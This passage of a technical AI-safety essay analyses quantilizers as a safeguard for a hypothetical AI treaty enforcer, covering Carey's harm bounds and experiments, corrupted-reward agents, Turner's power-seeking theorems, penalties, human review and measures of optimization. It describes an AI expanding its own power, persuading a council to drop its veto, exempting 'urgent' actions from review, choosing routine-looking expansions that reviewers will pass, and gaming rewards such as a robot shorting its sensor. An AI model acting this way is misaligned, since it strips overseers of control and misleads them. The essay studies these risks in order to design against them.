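Carey extends the bound to cover cases like this. If no action has an unscored benefit above $c$, we can add $c$ to the harm of every action, which makes all the harms non-negative and raises the officials' average to $k + c$. Applying the original bound and subtracting $c$ again gives

$$\text{expected unscored harm} \;\le\; \frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With $k = 0$, $c = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, the limit on harm is 99, which is exactly the harm the raids cause. At this quantile, each unit of possible hidden benefit raises the limit by 99 units.

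Carey proves that if unscored effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other rule takes some action more often than officials do and some other action less often. Suppose the first does large harm and the second does large good, balanced so that the officials' average looks fine. We can then make the rule's results as bad as we like by making both effects larger. This applies to a quantilizer with $q = 0.99$ as much as to one with $q = 0.01$.

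Carey also considers the case where harm has a limit but benefits don't. Maximizing then guarantees the best available score minus the largest possible harm, imitating guarantees the average score minus $k$, and the larger of these two figures is the best guarantee possible. Carey's theorem states that no rule can guarantee more than either figure. His proof supports only the weaker claim that no rule can guarantee more than the larger one, but this is enough for his conclusion that quantilizing has no advantage here.

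An enforcer probably comes closest to the case with limited benefits, because its worst actions could kill thousands of people and the unscored good done by a letter is usually small. But if ordinary contact with companies occasionally prevents a laboratory accident that would have started an epidemic, $c$ is very large and the guarantee offers little protection. MIRI reports that Taylor found a related weakness in quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Designers can reduce $c$ by adding known benefits to the mandate so that the score counts them.

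### Carey's experiments and the conditions of the theorem

Carey's three simulated tasks had different kinds of unscored effects, so they also show how much the theorem's conditions matter in practice. Because his systems knew the given reward of every demonstration, the experiments correspond to an enforcer with a perfectly accurate predictor.

| Task | Demonstrations | Reward given to the system | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
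|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | 901 | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Travel far without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

Carey recorded the car demonstrations himself and the hopping ones with a student volunteer. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. Only pinball met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because its unscored part was a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped and so could never be positive. Carey treats the unscored part in the other two tasks as unlimited in both directions.

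The quantilizers did best on the hopping task, even though it had no guarantee, and did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, despite having one there. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much harm a quantilizer does but doesn't guarantee that it will beat imitation.

A shortage of data may explain some of the pattern. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little for a neural network to learn from, while the top 1% of the hopping demonstrations is 38. Carey also trained each quantilizer only five times, so small differences from imitation may be due to chance. The experiments offer some hope that quantilizing helps even where the theorem doesn't apply, but they can't show how a quantilizer's harm changes with accuracy, which was perfect throughout.

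### Problems that unfold over time

The guarantee also weakens when harm depends on a sequence of choices. If the enforcer quantilizes at every step, the limits for each step multiply together. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which an agent receives false rewards in some states of its environment. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

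Their simplest quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold $\delta$, and stays there. It has no human base distribution, so its safety depends on false rewards being rare. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at least a share $1-\delta$ of states reach the threshold, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all states is corrupt. In the worst case, every corrupt state reaches the threshold and is really worth nothing, which leaves an average true reward of at least

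$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right)$$

The best threshold is $1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which guarantees the agent at least $(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$ of the maximum reward. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with one corrupt tile, which appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs:

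| Good tiles | Maximizing learner | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Choosing at random helped much more when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one. The quantilizers' results varied widely between runs because an agent that drew the corrupt tile stayed on it.

In most real tasks, an agent can't earn its reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose among whole policies. Everitt and colleagues show that picking at random from the highest-scoring policies may give little protection in this case. If an agent can reach one corrupt state by many routes, the top policies may all be different ways of collecting the same false reward. Suppose the enforcer's estimator counts a case as solved once a police database lists it as closed. The ten best-scoring plans could all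 be ways of getting a clerk to close the file, and choosing among them at random would not prevent that.

To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues require the candidate policies to earn their rewards in separate sets of states. The resulting guarantee is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states earns little in any of them, which pushes the threshold towards zero. They also consider the procedure impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy. LessWrong's *Quantilization* similarly describes quantilizers in general as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

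Taylor's bound still covers the false database entry if the base distribution consists of officials' whole policies and the enforcer quantilizes once. The bound then depends on how often officials' policies would lead to a false entry, however many ways there are to cause one. If one in 1,000 would, a 1% quantilizer produces a false entry in at most one case in ten. If one in 100 would, the bound allows a false entry every time, and a quantilizer whose estimator predicts database entries perfectly could produce one every time.

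## Does accurate scoring favour actions that expand the enforcer's own power?

Many actions that expand the enforcer's power really would prevent violations. The enforcer could stop more weapons work if it read every customs declaration instead of requesting them one at a time, if it had more inspectors, or if nobody could cancel its raids. The mandate doesn't count the loss of human control, so that loss is unscored harm. These actions are harder to deal with than a plan that ends in a false database entry, which scores well only because someone defined success badly. Operators who noticed the bad definition could change it.

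An estimator can raise a plan's score for these benefits only if it predicts them. Suppose a treaty council cancels one raid in five, and a raid that goes ahead closes the laboratory 90% of the time. An ordinary raid then succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 90% for a plan that first persuades the council to give up its veto. If the estimator's forecasts are typically off by 30 percentage points, it will rank the persuasion plan higher only about 66% of the time. If they are typically off by five points, it will do so more than 99% of the time.

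Much of the benefit of expanding the enforcer's power also comes later. Permanent access to customs records may help a little with the food company and a lot with the next hundred cases. Those later cases count toward the score only if the mandate is to prevent violations in general, rather than to stop one company's weapons work. Even then, they would hardly affect the ranking if the enforcer forecast them poorly. So improving long-range prediction probably matters more here than improving predictions of next week's inspection.

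### A worked example

This simple model uses made-up numbers. Suppose one official action in 10,000 expands the enforcer's power, and these actions serve the mandate 3 standard deviations better on average than ordinary ones, with the same spread. In the earlier example, officials delay a weapons project by six months on average, with a standard deviation of two months, so actions that expand the enforcer's power would delay it by twelve months on average. The enforcer uses a 1% quantile.

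As before, the score equals ρ times the outcome plus noise. Ordinary actions score 0 on average, and expanding actions score 3ρ, in both cases with a standard deviation of 1. Expanding actions are too rare to move the cut-off noticeably, so it stays at 2.33. The share of them that reaches it is

$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - 3\rho)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With ρ = 0.3, expanding actions score 0.9 on average. An action must score 1.43 standard deviations above that average to reach the cut-off, and 7.7% do. With ρ = 0.99, the average is 2.97, which is above the cut-off, and 74% of expanding actions reach it.

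Every action above the cut-off becomes 100 times as likely as it was among officials. Over 10,000 decisions, officials would take one expanding action on average. The enforcer would take about 8 ($100 \times 0.077$) with the weak estimator and about 74 with the strong one. The worst case under the $1/q$ bound is 100.

These actions have lasting effects, so it also matters how soon the first one happens. At ten decisions a day, officials would go an average of 1,000 days before taking one. The enforcer would take about 130 days with the weak estimator and two weeks with the strong one. If the first expansion gives the estimator more data, its accuracy may rise, and the next expansion will then tend to come sooner.

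### When expansion doesn't help

The result depends heavily on how much better expanding actions are for the mandate. The table gives the expected number of expanding actions in 10,000 decisions:

| Average advantage for the mandate | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 1 | 20 | 57 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 | 8 | 20 | 65 | 74 |
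| 1 standard deviation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 standard deviation worse | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Absent from the base distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If expansion makes no difference to the mandate, accuracy has no effect on how often the enforcer chooses it. If expansion hurts the mandate, as it well could, accuracy makes it rarer. For example, states might leave the treaty if the enforcer read all their citizens' messages, and inspectors might get more false leads than they could check. A good estimator would predict both problems and give the plan a lower score. It would still give high scores to expansions that cause no such problems, which may be the hardest to reverse.

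The zeros in the last row hold only if power can't also grow through ordinary actions. Suppose officials grant temporary access to a country's phone records and, at each monthly review, let it lapse half the time. They would renew it twelve times in a row only once in 4,096 cases. If renewal always scores higher than lapsing, an enforcer with an accurate estimator will renew it all twelve times.

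Low accuracy doesn't guarantee restraint here either. Suppose an estimator can only recognize expanding actions, which it scores 1, and gives every other action 0. If expanding actions have an advantage of 3 standard deviations, its accuracy across all candidates is only about 0.03, because it can't distinguish between the other 9,999 actions in 10,000. But every expanding action outscores every ordinary one, so the enforcer takes an expanding action in 100 of every 10,000 decisions, which is the worst case. The estimator in the worked example is equally accurate for all kinds of action. A real one might learn that more surveillance means more arrests long before it could distinguish a good letter from a bad one.

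### A theorem about most goals

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove a general result about power-seeking that covers quantilizers. They introduce it with an example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a player that maximizes value stays alive in twice as many cases as it dies.

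The proof works by swapping values. If a goal leads the player to choose death, swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a goal that leads it to choose the cherry. Swapping the values of death and the apple gives a goal that leads it to choose the apple. Each goal that favours death thus corresponds to at least two that favour survival. More generally, if the options that require power contain $n$ copies of the options that don't, at least $n$ times as many versions of any goal favour the options that require power as favour the others. Turner and Tadepalli count going right as seeking power because it keeps more options open.

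The theorem holds for maximizers, best-of-n, quantilizers with any quantile, and even agents that minimize value, so it gives no reason to expect a mild selector to avoid the tendency. But mildness matters in the Pac-Man example. A quantilizer that picks at random between the two best of the three outcomes is more likely to survive than to die under two of the six goals, and equally likely to do either under the other four.

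For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli assume a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. They need this assumption because their proof swaps the values of two outcomes, and the swap must not change how likely the base distribution is to produce them. They conjecture that the result also holds whenever each option in the larger, power-requiring set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller set.

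An enforcer that imitates officials meets neither condition, because drastic expansions are much rarer than letters. Suppose it has one ordinary option with a base probability of 99.99% and two expanding options that share the remaining 0.01% equally. With a 1% quantile, it can choose an expanding option at most 1% of the time. This base distribution therefore makes the ordinary option more likely under all six orders of the values, which reverses the theorem's conclusion.

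The theorem also covers only most goals and doesn't identify which ones. An earlier paper on agents that choose perfectly, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), notes that what such agents "tend" to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about their goals. Counting the rearrangements of each goal avoids the need to choose a prior, but it gives absurd goals the same weight as sensible ones. The enforcer has one mandate, which might be among the goals the theorem covers or among the exceptions. Its designers would learn more by asking whether wider surveillance and fewer vetoes help prevent banned weapons work, which they plausibly do whether or not the theorem covers the mandate.

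The result for quantilizers assumes that they rank options by their true expected value, so it doesn't address the effect of accuracy. Turner and Tadepalli discuss a related case in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about collecting treasure in a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is given for collecting items. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can find the rooms beyond, so changing the rewards can send it there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect in this way, and so more prone to seek power. An enforcer's estimator doesn't have to discover candidate actions, because the base distribution supplies them, but it does have to work out how access to customs records today could lead to fewer hidden laboratories in three years. A weak estimator may be unable to do that,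 just as DQN was unable to leave the first room.

### Will its successors be mild?

The enforcer could expand its power by improving itself or building new agents, and doing so could remove the quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* says a quantilizing agent has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" in either case. The enforcer's mildness comes from how it chooses actions, and nothing in its mandate rewards it for passing on that way of choosing.

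Writers first raised this problem for satisficers, agents that accept any result above some threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that wants nine paperclips and is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten. According to *soft optimizer*, a satisficer may build a maximizer as readily as another satisficer. *not all non maximisers become maximisers* goes further and claims that a satisficer would sometimes prefer to become a maximizer. It also describes an agent designed to keep its expected result between an upper and a lower limit. This agent generally wouldn't turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer might overshoot the upper limit, but the post concedes that the design isn't directly useful for anything.

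Quantilizers do somewhat better because they choose a successor from the base distribution, like any other action. If officials would hardly ever hand over to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. But a successor may arrive as a routine software update. Suppose one official decision in 1,000 approves an update that makes the enforcer always choose the best candidate instead of picking at random from the top ten. A 1% quantilizer could approve that update in up to one decision in ten.

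A more accurate estimator also increases what the enforcer would gain from such an update, and is more likely to detect that gain. Taking the best of 1,000 candidates instead of a random one from the top ten raises the selection intensity from 2.65 to 3.24. In the example of the delayed weapons project, this adds about ten days of delay per case at ρ = 0.3 and about a month at ρ = 0.9.

The $1/q$ bound also covers successors if the harm of approving an update includes everything the new system goes on to do. But the officials' average harm then includes the small chance that an official approves a disastrous system. The record of past decisions contains no such approval, and a single one could do more harm than all the recorded decisions combined.

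It is unclear whether an intelligent agent would keep choosing by lottery at all. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* points out that an agent with an ordinary utility function has no reason to randomize except between equally good actions, so reflection pushes it towards always taking the best one. The post then argues that a different kind of agent would keep choosing at random however intelligent it became. Another possible answer is to confine all decision-making to fixed, known procedures that the agent can't replace, an exception that *soft optimizer* allows for satisficers. Only the enforcer's operators could then change its selector, quantile or estimator. The enforcer could still recommend changes, and operators who trusted its forecasts might accept them.

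### What a human-like base distribution can do

The simplest reply to the power argument is that careful officials don't seize power. MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer is less likely to adopt policies that take control of resources if the base distribution gives those policies low probability. In the worked example, actions that expand the enforcer's power never make up more than 1% of its decisions.

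The reply is much weaker for the modest expansions of power that officials regularly seek, such as larger budgets, more data and longer emergency powers. Suppose one official action in 200 is a request of this kind, again with an advantage of 3 standard deviations. Such requests then make up about 4% of the enforcer's decisions when ρ = 0.3 and about a third when ρ = 0.99. Each request would be ordinary on its own, but an enforcer that used a third of its decisions to seek more power would behave very differently from the agency it imitates.

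Retraining can also weaken the protection. If operators train the next model of official behaviour on the enforcer's own decisions, the new base distribution will already favour the actions the enforcer selected. An expansion that began at one in 10,000 could make up one in 100 of the first enforcer's decisions, and all of the decisions of a second enforcer trained on that record. Operators can prevent this by keeping the enforcer's decisions out of the training data, although human officials who work beside it may pick up its habits anyway.

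### What a penalty for expansion can do

Designers can also change the mandate so that expansion lowers the score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops one such method, called attainable utility preservation. It rewards an agent for completing its task but penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. An agent that gains control of a factory can achieve many more goals, so the method penalizes it even if nobody listed factories as off limits. The method made agents more cautious in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by simple rules. In the small worlds, it worked even when the other goals were random.

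With a large enough penalty on actions that expand the enforcer's power, more accurate scoring makes those actions rarer. If each expanding action loses 4 standard deviations of score, its lead of 3 becomes a deficit of 1. If the estimator also forecasts the penalized outcome as accurately as it did the original one, the table's row for harmful expansions applies. The enforcer then expands its power 0.4 times in 10,000 decisions at ρ = 0.3 and 0.05 times at ρ = 0.99, both below the officials' own rate.

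This works only for expansions that the penalty detects. Suppose it misses one in ten because the designers didn't know how to describe them. One example is a plan that makes customs officers so dependent on the enforcer's forecasts that they stop checking shipments themselves. The missed actions keep their full advantage, and with ρ = 0.99 the enforcer takes about 7 of them in 10,000 decisions. That is down from a total of 74 without the penalty, but it is still about seven times the officials' rate for expansions of every kind.

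Another drawback of attainable utility preservation is that it would seem to discourage an enforcer from giving up emergency powers as well as acquiring them, because it penalizes any change in the agent's abilities. Designers could penalize only gains, but they would then have to decide what level of power counts as normal, and that level could creep upwards. Turner himself says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

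### What human review can do

Reviewers could inspect each chosen action before the enforcer carries it out. If they stop nine in ten of the actions that expand its power, the number that get through per 10,000 decisions falls from 74 to about 7 with the strong estimator and from 8 to about 0.8 with the weak one. Review lowers both figures by the same factor, so the strong estimator still leads to nearly ten times as many.

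An accurate estimator may also learn to predict the reviewers' decisions. An action they will refuse does nothing for the mandate, so it should score low. Suppose half of all expansions look alarming and reviewers always refuse them, while the other half look routine and always pass. If the estimator ignores review, the strong version selects 37 of each in 10,000 decisions, and the reviewers refuse the 37 alarming ones. If it predicts review, it ranks the alarming ones low and rarely selects them. The 37 routine-looking expansions go through either way, but in the second case the operators lose nearly all the refusals that might have warned them.

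A maximizer that lost its alarming options could choose routine-looking ones every time. But the quantilizer can't make those more than 100 times as likely as they were among officials, so at most 50 of them go through in 10,000 decisions.

Review also depends on people keeping the authority to refuse, and some expansions take that authority away. In the treaty council example, the high-scoring plan was to persuade the council to give up its veto. If seven expansions in 10,000 decisions get past the reviewers and one of them exempts "urgent" cases from review, the reviewers will never see later expansions that the enforcer files as urgent. Operators could prevent the enforcer from changing the review rules, for example by requiring a treaty amendment for any change. That would protect the formal power to refuse, though reviewers who had seen thousands of good recommendations might rarely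 use it.

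## Is a count of bits a good measure of how strongly the enforcer optimizes?

Of 10,000 decisions, about 8 expanded the enforcer's power when it used a weak estimator, and 74 did when it used a strong one. The enforcer applied 6.64 bits of selection per decision in both cases, so tracking only that number would have missed the change. Another measure, also in bits, is based on what the enforcer achieves instead of what it chooses.

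Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described this measure in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank every possible outcome by someone's preferences, then find the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The smaller the share, the more optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review from 2023, weights the outcomes by a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. The measure for an outcome $x$ is then

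$$OP(x) = \log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}$$

Achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes $\log_2(8/2)$, or 2 bits. For the enforcer, the natural default is the range of outcomes that officials' actions would produce. If one official action in 1,000 delays a weapons project by a year or more, a delay of exactly a year counts as about 10 bits.

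This measure depends on the estimator's accuracy, unlike the bits of selection. Officials average 1.44 bits on it because some of their actions turn out better than others. A 1% quantilizer with a useless estimator also averages 1.44 bits, and one with a perfect estimator averages 6.64 bits more. If score and outcome are jointly normal, numerical integration gives an excess over officials of about 1.3 bits for ρ = 0.3, 2.5 for ρ = 0.5 and 5.7 for ρ = 0.9.

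### Ranks ignore how much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The review objects that the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is only slightly better than the worst. To capture this difference, a measure must use utilities, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome is. None of the proposals in the review does this satisfactorily.

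Measuring optimization is difficult because utilities have no natural unit or zero. Doubling them all, or adding 10 to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimization. A measure proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth fails this test. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, then calculates how many bits a code based on those probabilities would need, on average, to describe the result of an action. Fewer bits mean more optimization. But the average falls by one bit for each extra unit of expected utility, so if operators recorded delays in weeks instead of months, the enforcer would appear to optimize more than four times as hard.

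The review also tries measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome, by calculating what share of the officials' average gain over that outcome comes from outcomes at least as good as $x$. Suppose official actions delay a project by 5 months half the time, by 6 months 40% of the time and by 15 months 10% of the time. The worst outcome is then the 5-month delay, and the average gain over it is 1.4 months. The 15-month delays contribute 1.0 of those 1.4 months, so a 15-month delay scores $\log_2 1.4$, or 0.49 bits. Adding an outcome that is as bad as losing 1,000 months, but never happens, raises the score of the same delay to 3.31 bits.

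Under the review's own definition, such an addition raises the measure towards Yudkowsky's, which is 3.32 bits here, although the review says it can make the measure arbitrarily low. The objection is still valid, because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the measure at all.

We could instead measure the smallest divergence from the default that would have produced an equally good average. This measure doesn't depend on the unit, and it excludes divergence that doesn't improve the average, such as the 4.32 bits an enforcer can add by breaking ties alphabetically.

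Wasted divergence is common in practice. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, a difference the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes. *Scaling Laws* therefore warns against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared by how far each had raised the proxy score. So if operators trained a network by reinforcement learning to replace the enforcer's sampling, the bit count might rise a great deal with little change in results.

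### Optimization that the default already contains

Both kinds of bits are measured from a default, and neither counts any optimization that went into making that default. Yudkowsky similarly says that people credit few bits to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. In his example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the programmers optimized once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to optimize again in every game.

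Suppose the enforcer's developers train the base model on all official decisions, then fine-tune it on the 1% that worked best. A 1% quantilizer that uses the new base picks from the top 1% of that 1%, or the best 1 in 10,000 of the original decisions. That is 13.3 bits relative to the original officials, but the enforcer's log still records 6.64 because it measures from the new base. After another such round of fine-tuning, the log would again record 6.64, though the distance from the original officials would be about 20 bits.

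A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about quantilizers built from language models, suggests making use of this drift. The user would ask such a model for the work of a pretty good biologist while training it on its own outputs, and the standard for "pretty good" would rise over time. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer than asking directly for the work of the world's best biologist.

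The default can also change without any training. Suppose one official action in 100 would close a hidden laboratory, so closing it counts as 6.6 bits. Violators then move their work to better hiding places, and only one official action in 1,000 succeeds. Closing a laboratory now counts as 10 bits, even if the enforcer does exactly what it did before. A commenter on the 2023 review makes the same point about getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thinks that working out the right default is basically the whole problem.

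Another commenter objected that if we knew exactly how an optimizer worked, its results would never surprise us, and it would score zero. The reply was that the default is what we would expect without the optimizer. For most optimizers, that is hard to specify. It is easier for a quantilized enforcer because its base distribution is explicit and operators can sample from it. However, they would have to keep a copy of the original distribution and compare later versions with it.

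### When a few outcomes are enormous

Even with a fixed default and perfect scores, the same number of bits can have very different effects. Suppose the outcome is the number of lives an action saves, and the share of official actions that save more than $x$ lives is $1/x^2$, for $x$ of at least 1. This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2. The average official action saves two lives, and one in a million saves more than 1,000. With perfect scores, a quantilizer saves $2/\sqrt{q}$ lives on average. The last column gives the shift for normally distributed outcomes, for comparison:

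| Quantile | Bits of selection | Average, Pareto outcomes | Average shift, normal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 lives | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 6.3 lives | 1.76 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 20 lives | 2.67 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 63 lives | 3.37 standard deviations |
| 0.000001 | 19.93 | 2,000 lives | 4.95 standard deviations |

Each additional bit multiplies the Pareto average by 1.41. With normal outcomes, each additional bit adds less to the average than the one before. The Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 has an infinite standard deviation, so the two columns have different units and the correlation ρ is undefined for Pareto outcomes. Operators would need some other measure of accuracy for them.

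Extra samples also help more when gains are heavy-tailed. With bell-shaped scores, going from a thousand candidates to a million made the shift from best-of-n only 1.5 times as large. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that for Pareto gains, the median result of best-of-K grows as $K^{1/\alpha}$, where α is the tail index. The paper assumes a tail index above 2, but the formula for the median doesn't need that. At a tail index of 2, a thousand times as many candidates make the median best result about 32 times as large. If enforcement outcomes look like this, extra computing power is a strong substitute for accuracy.

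*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the usual limit on average gain from an assumption about the tails of the reward distribution. If rewards under the base distribution have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the average gain can't exceed a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. No optimization method can beat this limit, but heavier tails in the base distribution loosen it.

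*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers part of the range between normal and Pareto distributions. If the share of outcomes above $x$ falls roughly as $e^{-x^\theta}$, the gain from best-of-n grows at most in proportion to $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. Doubling the bits then multiplies this limit by about 1.4 for bell-shaped outcomes ($\theta = 2$), 2 for exponential ones ($\theta = 1$) and 4 when $\theta = 0.5$.

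With Pareto outcomes, a budget of bits may not limit the enforcer at all. Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that when a quantity has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average with almost no divergence, and this applies to real outcomes as well as to false scores. A policy that picks a one-in-a-trillion action in one decision out of 1,000, and otherwise imitates the officials, again diverges from them by only about 0.03 bits, but here it saves about 2,000 lives on average. The 0.1% quantilizer diverges by almost 10 bits and saves 63 lives on average.

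The smallest divergence needed to reach a given average therefore can't measure optimization either, because it is effectively zero for every average. A limit on how much likelier any single action can become still bounds the average. If no action can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was among officials, the average can't exceed 63 lives. The quantilizer's $1/q$ ceiling is a limit of this kind, so it restrains an enforcer in cases where a cap on bits would not.

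All this assumes that the scores are perfect. Gui and colleagues showed that if the scoring errors have heavy tails and the outcomes don't, strict selection brings the average outcome back to the officials' level.

### What a password is worth

The same choice can have much more influence on an outcome when the chooser has more information. Suppose a lamp lights only when its two switches are in different positions. Someone sets the first switch by tossing a coin, and you set the second. Your choice doesn't change the odds of the lamp lighting unless you can see the first switch. Seeing it lets you decide whether the lamp lights, so observing one bit gives you one bit of control.

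Wentworth conjectured that this was the best possible rate, so observing n extra bits could never add more than n bits of optimization. He gave a system a random goal and measured optimization by how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. In the lamp example, the goal is "on" or "off", and the onlooker learns the goal if you can see the first switch and learns nothing about it otherwise.

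He then accepted a counterexample. A machine takes a 50-bit password and a million-bit message. It outputs the message if the password is right and zero otherwise. A system that has to guess the password gets it right once in $2^{50}$ attempts, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit of the output. A system that has seen the password controls all million bits, so observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of control.

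The password is useless to someone who doesn't know what it opens, and this knowledge seems to take bits as well. But the enforcer's estimator would already have learned a great deal about how laboratories, suppliers and police forces work, so a small new fact could be enough to make a rare action succeed.

Suppose a laboratory keeps its whole stock of a pathogen in one of 1,024 storage lockers, and officials have time to open only one. Choosing at random, they find the stock once in 1,024 cases. An informant's tip then gives the estimator 10 bits of information, enough to identify the right locker. A 1% quantilizer now opens that locker in about 10% of cases, and a 0.1% quantilizer does so in about 98%. The tip changes neither quantile, so the bits of selection stay the same. The benefit also depends on what is in the locker, but finding a single vial takes as many bits as finding enough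 material for a war.

A quantilizer has one protection here, because however accurate its estimator is, it can select a working action only if the base distribution produces one. If officials could only guess a 50-bit password at random, a 1% quantilizer would raise their chance of guessing correctly from about one in $10^{15}$ to at most one in $10^{13}$, even if its estimator scored every guess perfectly.

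Choosing step by step removes this protection. Suppose the enforcer enters the password one binary digit at a time, and the base distribution proposes 0 and 1 equally often. At each step, the estimator ranks the correct digit higher. With $q = 0.5$, a very mild setting, the enforcer keeps the better half of its candidates at each step, so it always enters all fifty digits correctly.

### Is a 1% quantile weak or strong?

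A 1% quantilizer's 6.64 bits can seem too few to be useful or too many to be safe. Adam Jermyn worries about both in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He considers a quantilizer whose base distribution is a language model with a prompt such as "You are a good person who wants to accomplish" some task. Taking a single sample is about as safe and useful as asking a good person. Quantilizing adds $\log_2(1/q)$ bits but takes about $1/q$ samples, and Jermyn thinks developers would probably gain more by training a bigger model for longer.

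He also argues that a quantilizer is dangerous to the extent that it is useful. As $q$ shrinks, the model can imitate a biologist on the best day of their life, or one more capable than any who exists, and such people can do more harm. Rarer samples are also more likely to come from something that isn't like a human at all, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

His objection about cost seems weaker for an enforcer than for a chatbot, because an enforcer that makes ten important decisions a day could probably generate 1,000 candidates for each. A commenter also suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, much as Carey did, which would avoid the repeated sampling.

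A small number of bits can also produce a large gain. In the food-company case, the same 6.64 bits raised the chance of closing the laboratory from 1% to 13% with an estimator with an accuracy of 0.5, and to 100% with a perfect one.

Jermyn is right about the danger when operators shrink the quantile, because that raises the limit on harm as well as the enforcer's usefulness. Better prediction makes the enforcer more useful without raising that limit. Another commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that search for the best action without a generative model, not to make a generative model safer.

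One critic thinks quantilizers fail for a different reason. The critic argues that a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ performs as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only $n$ bits, give or take a constant number of bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and were not satisfied, so the critic sees little reason to be satisfied with quantilizers.

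If random strategies are strings of random bits in a suitable code, roughly one in $2^n$ begins with the same bits as the best strategy that can be written in $n$ bits, and so does the same thing. A quantilizer that keeps only about the top $2^{-n}$ of strategies must therefore do at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, the limited optimizer can pick a strategy from the top $2^{-n}$ by outputting its number in a list of strategies drawn at random. About one in $2^n$ strategies on the list belongs to that top fraction, so the first one usually has a number not much above $2^n$, which takes about $n$ bits to write.

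A 1% quantilizing enforcer with a perfect estimator is roughly like a flawless optimizer that can only choose a number from 1 to 100, after which an imitation official carries out the action with that number. With a less accurate estimator, the optimizer has the same 100 choices but chooses less well.

What the optimizer can do with so few bits depends on the list. Imagine a humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee. If the list consists of random motor signals, nearly every entry leaves the robot twitching on the floor, and getting any coffee would take an extremely small quantile. A quantile that small could also let through almost anything else describable in that many bits, including a program that seeks power. If the list comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 25% quantile is enough, and the 2 bits of optimization it allows can't make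 the robot do much that those people wouldn't do.

The comparison covers how well the two systems achieve their goal but not how much harm they do. A limited optimizer with a fixed list would choose the same entry whenever the same case came up, so it would lack the quantilizer's limit on how often it takes a rare action.

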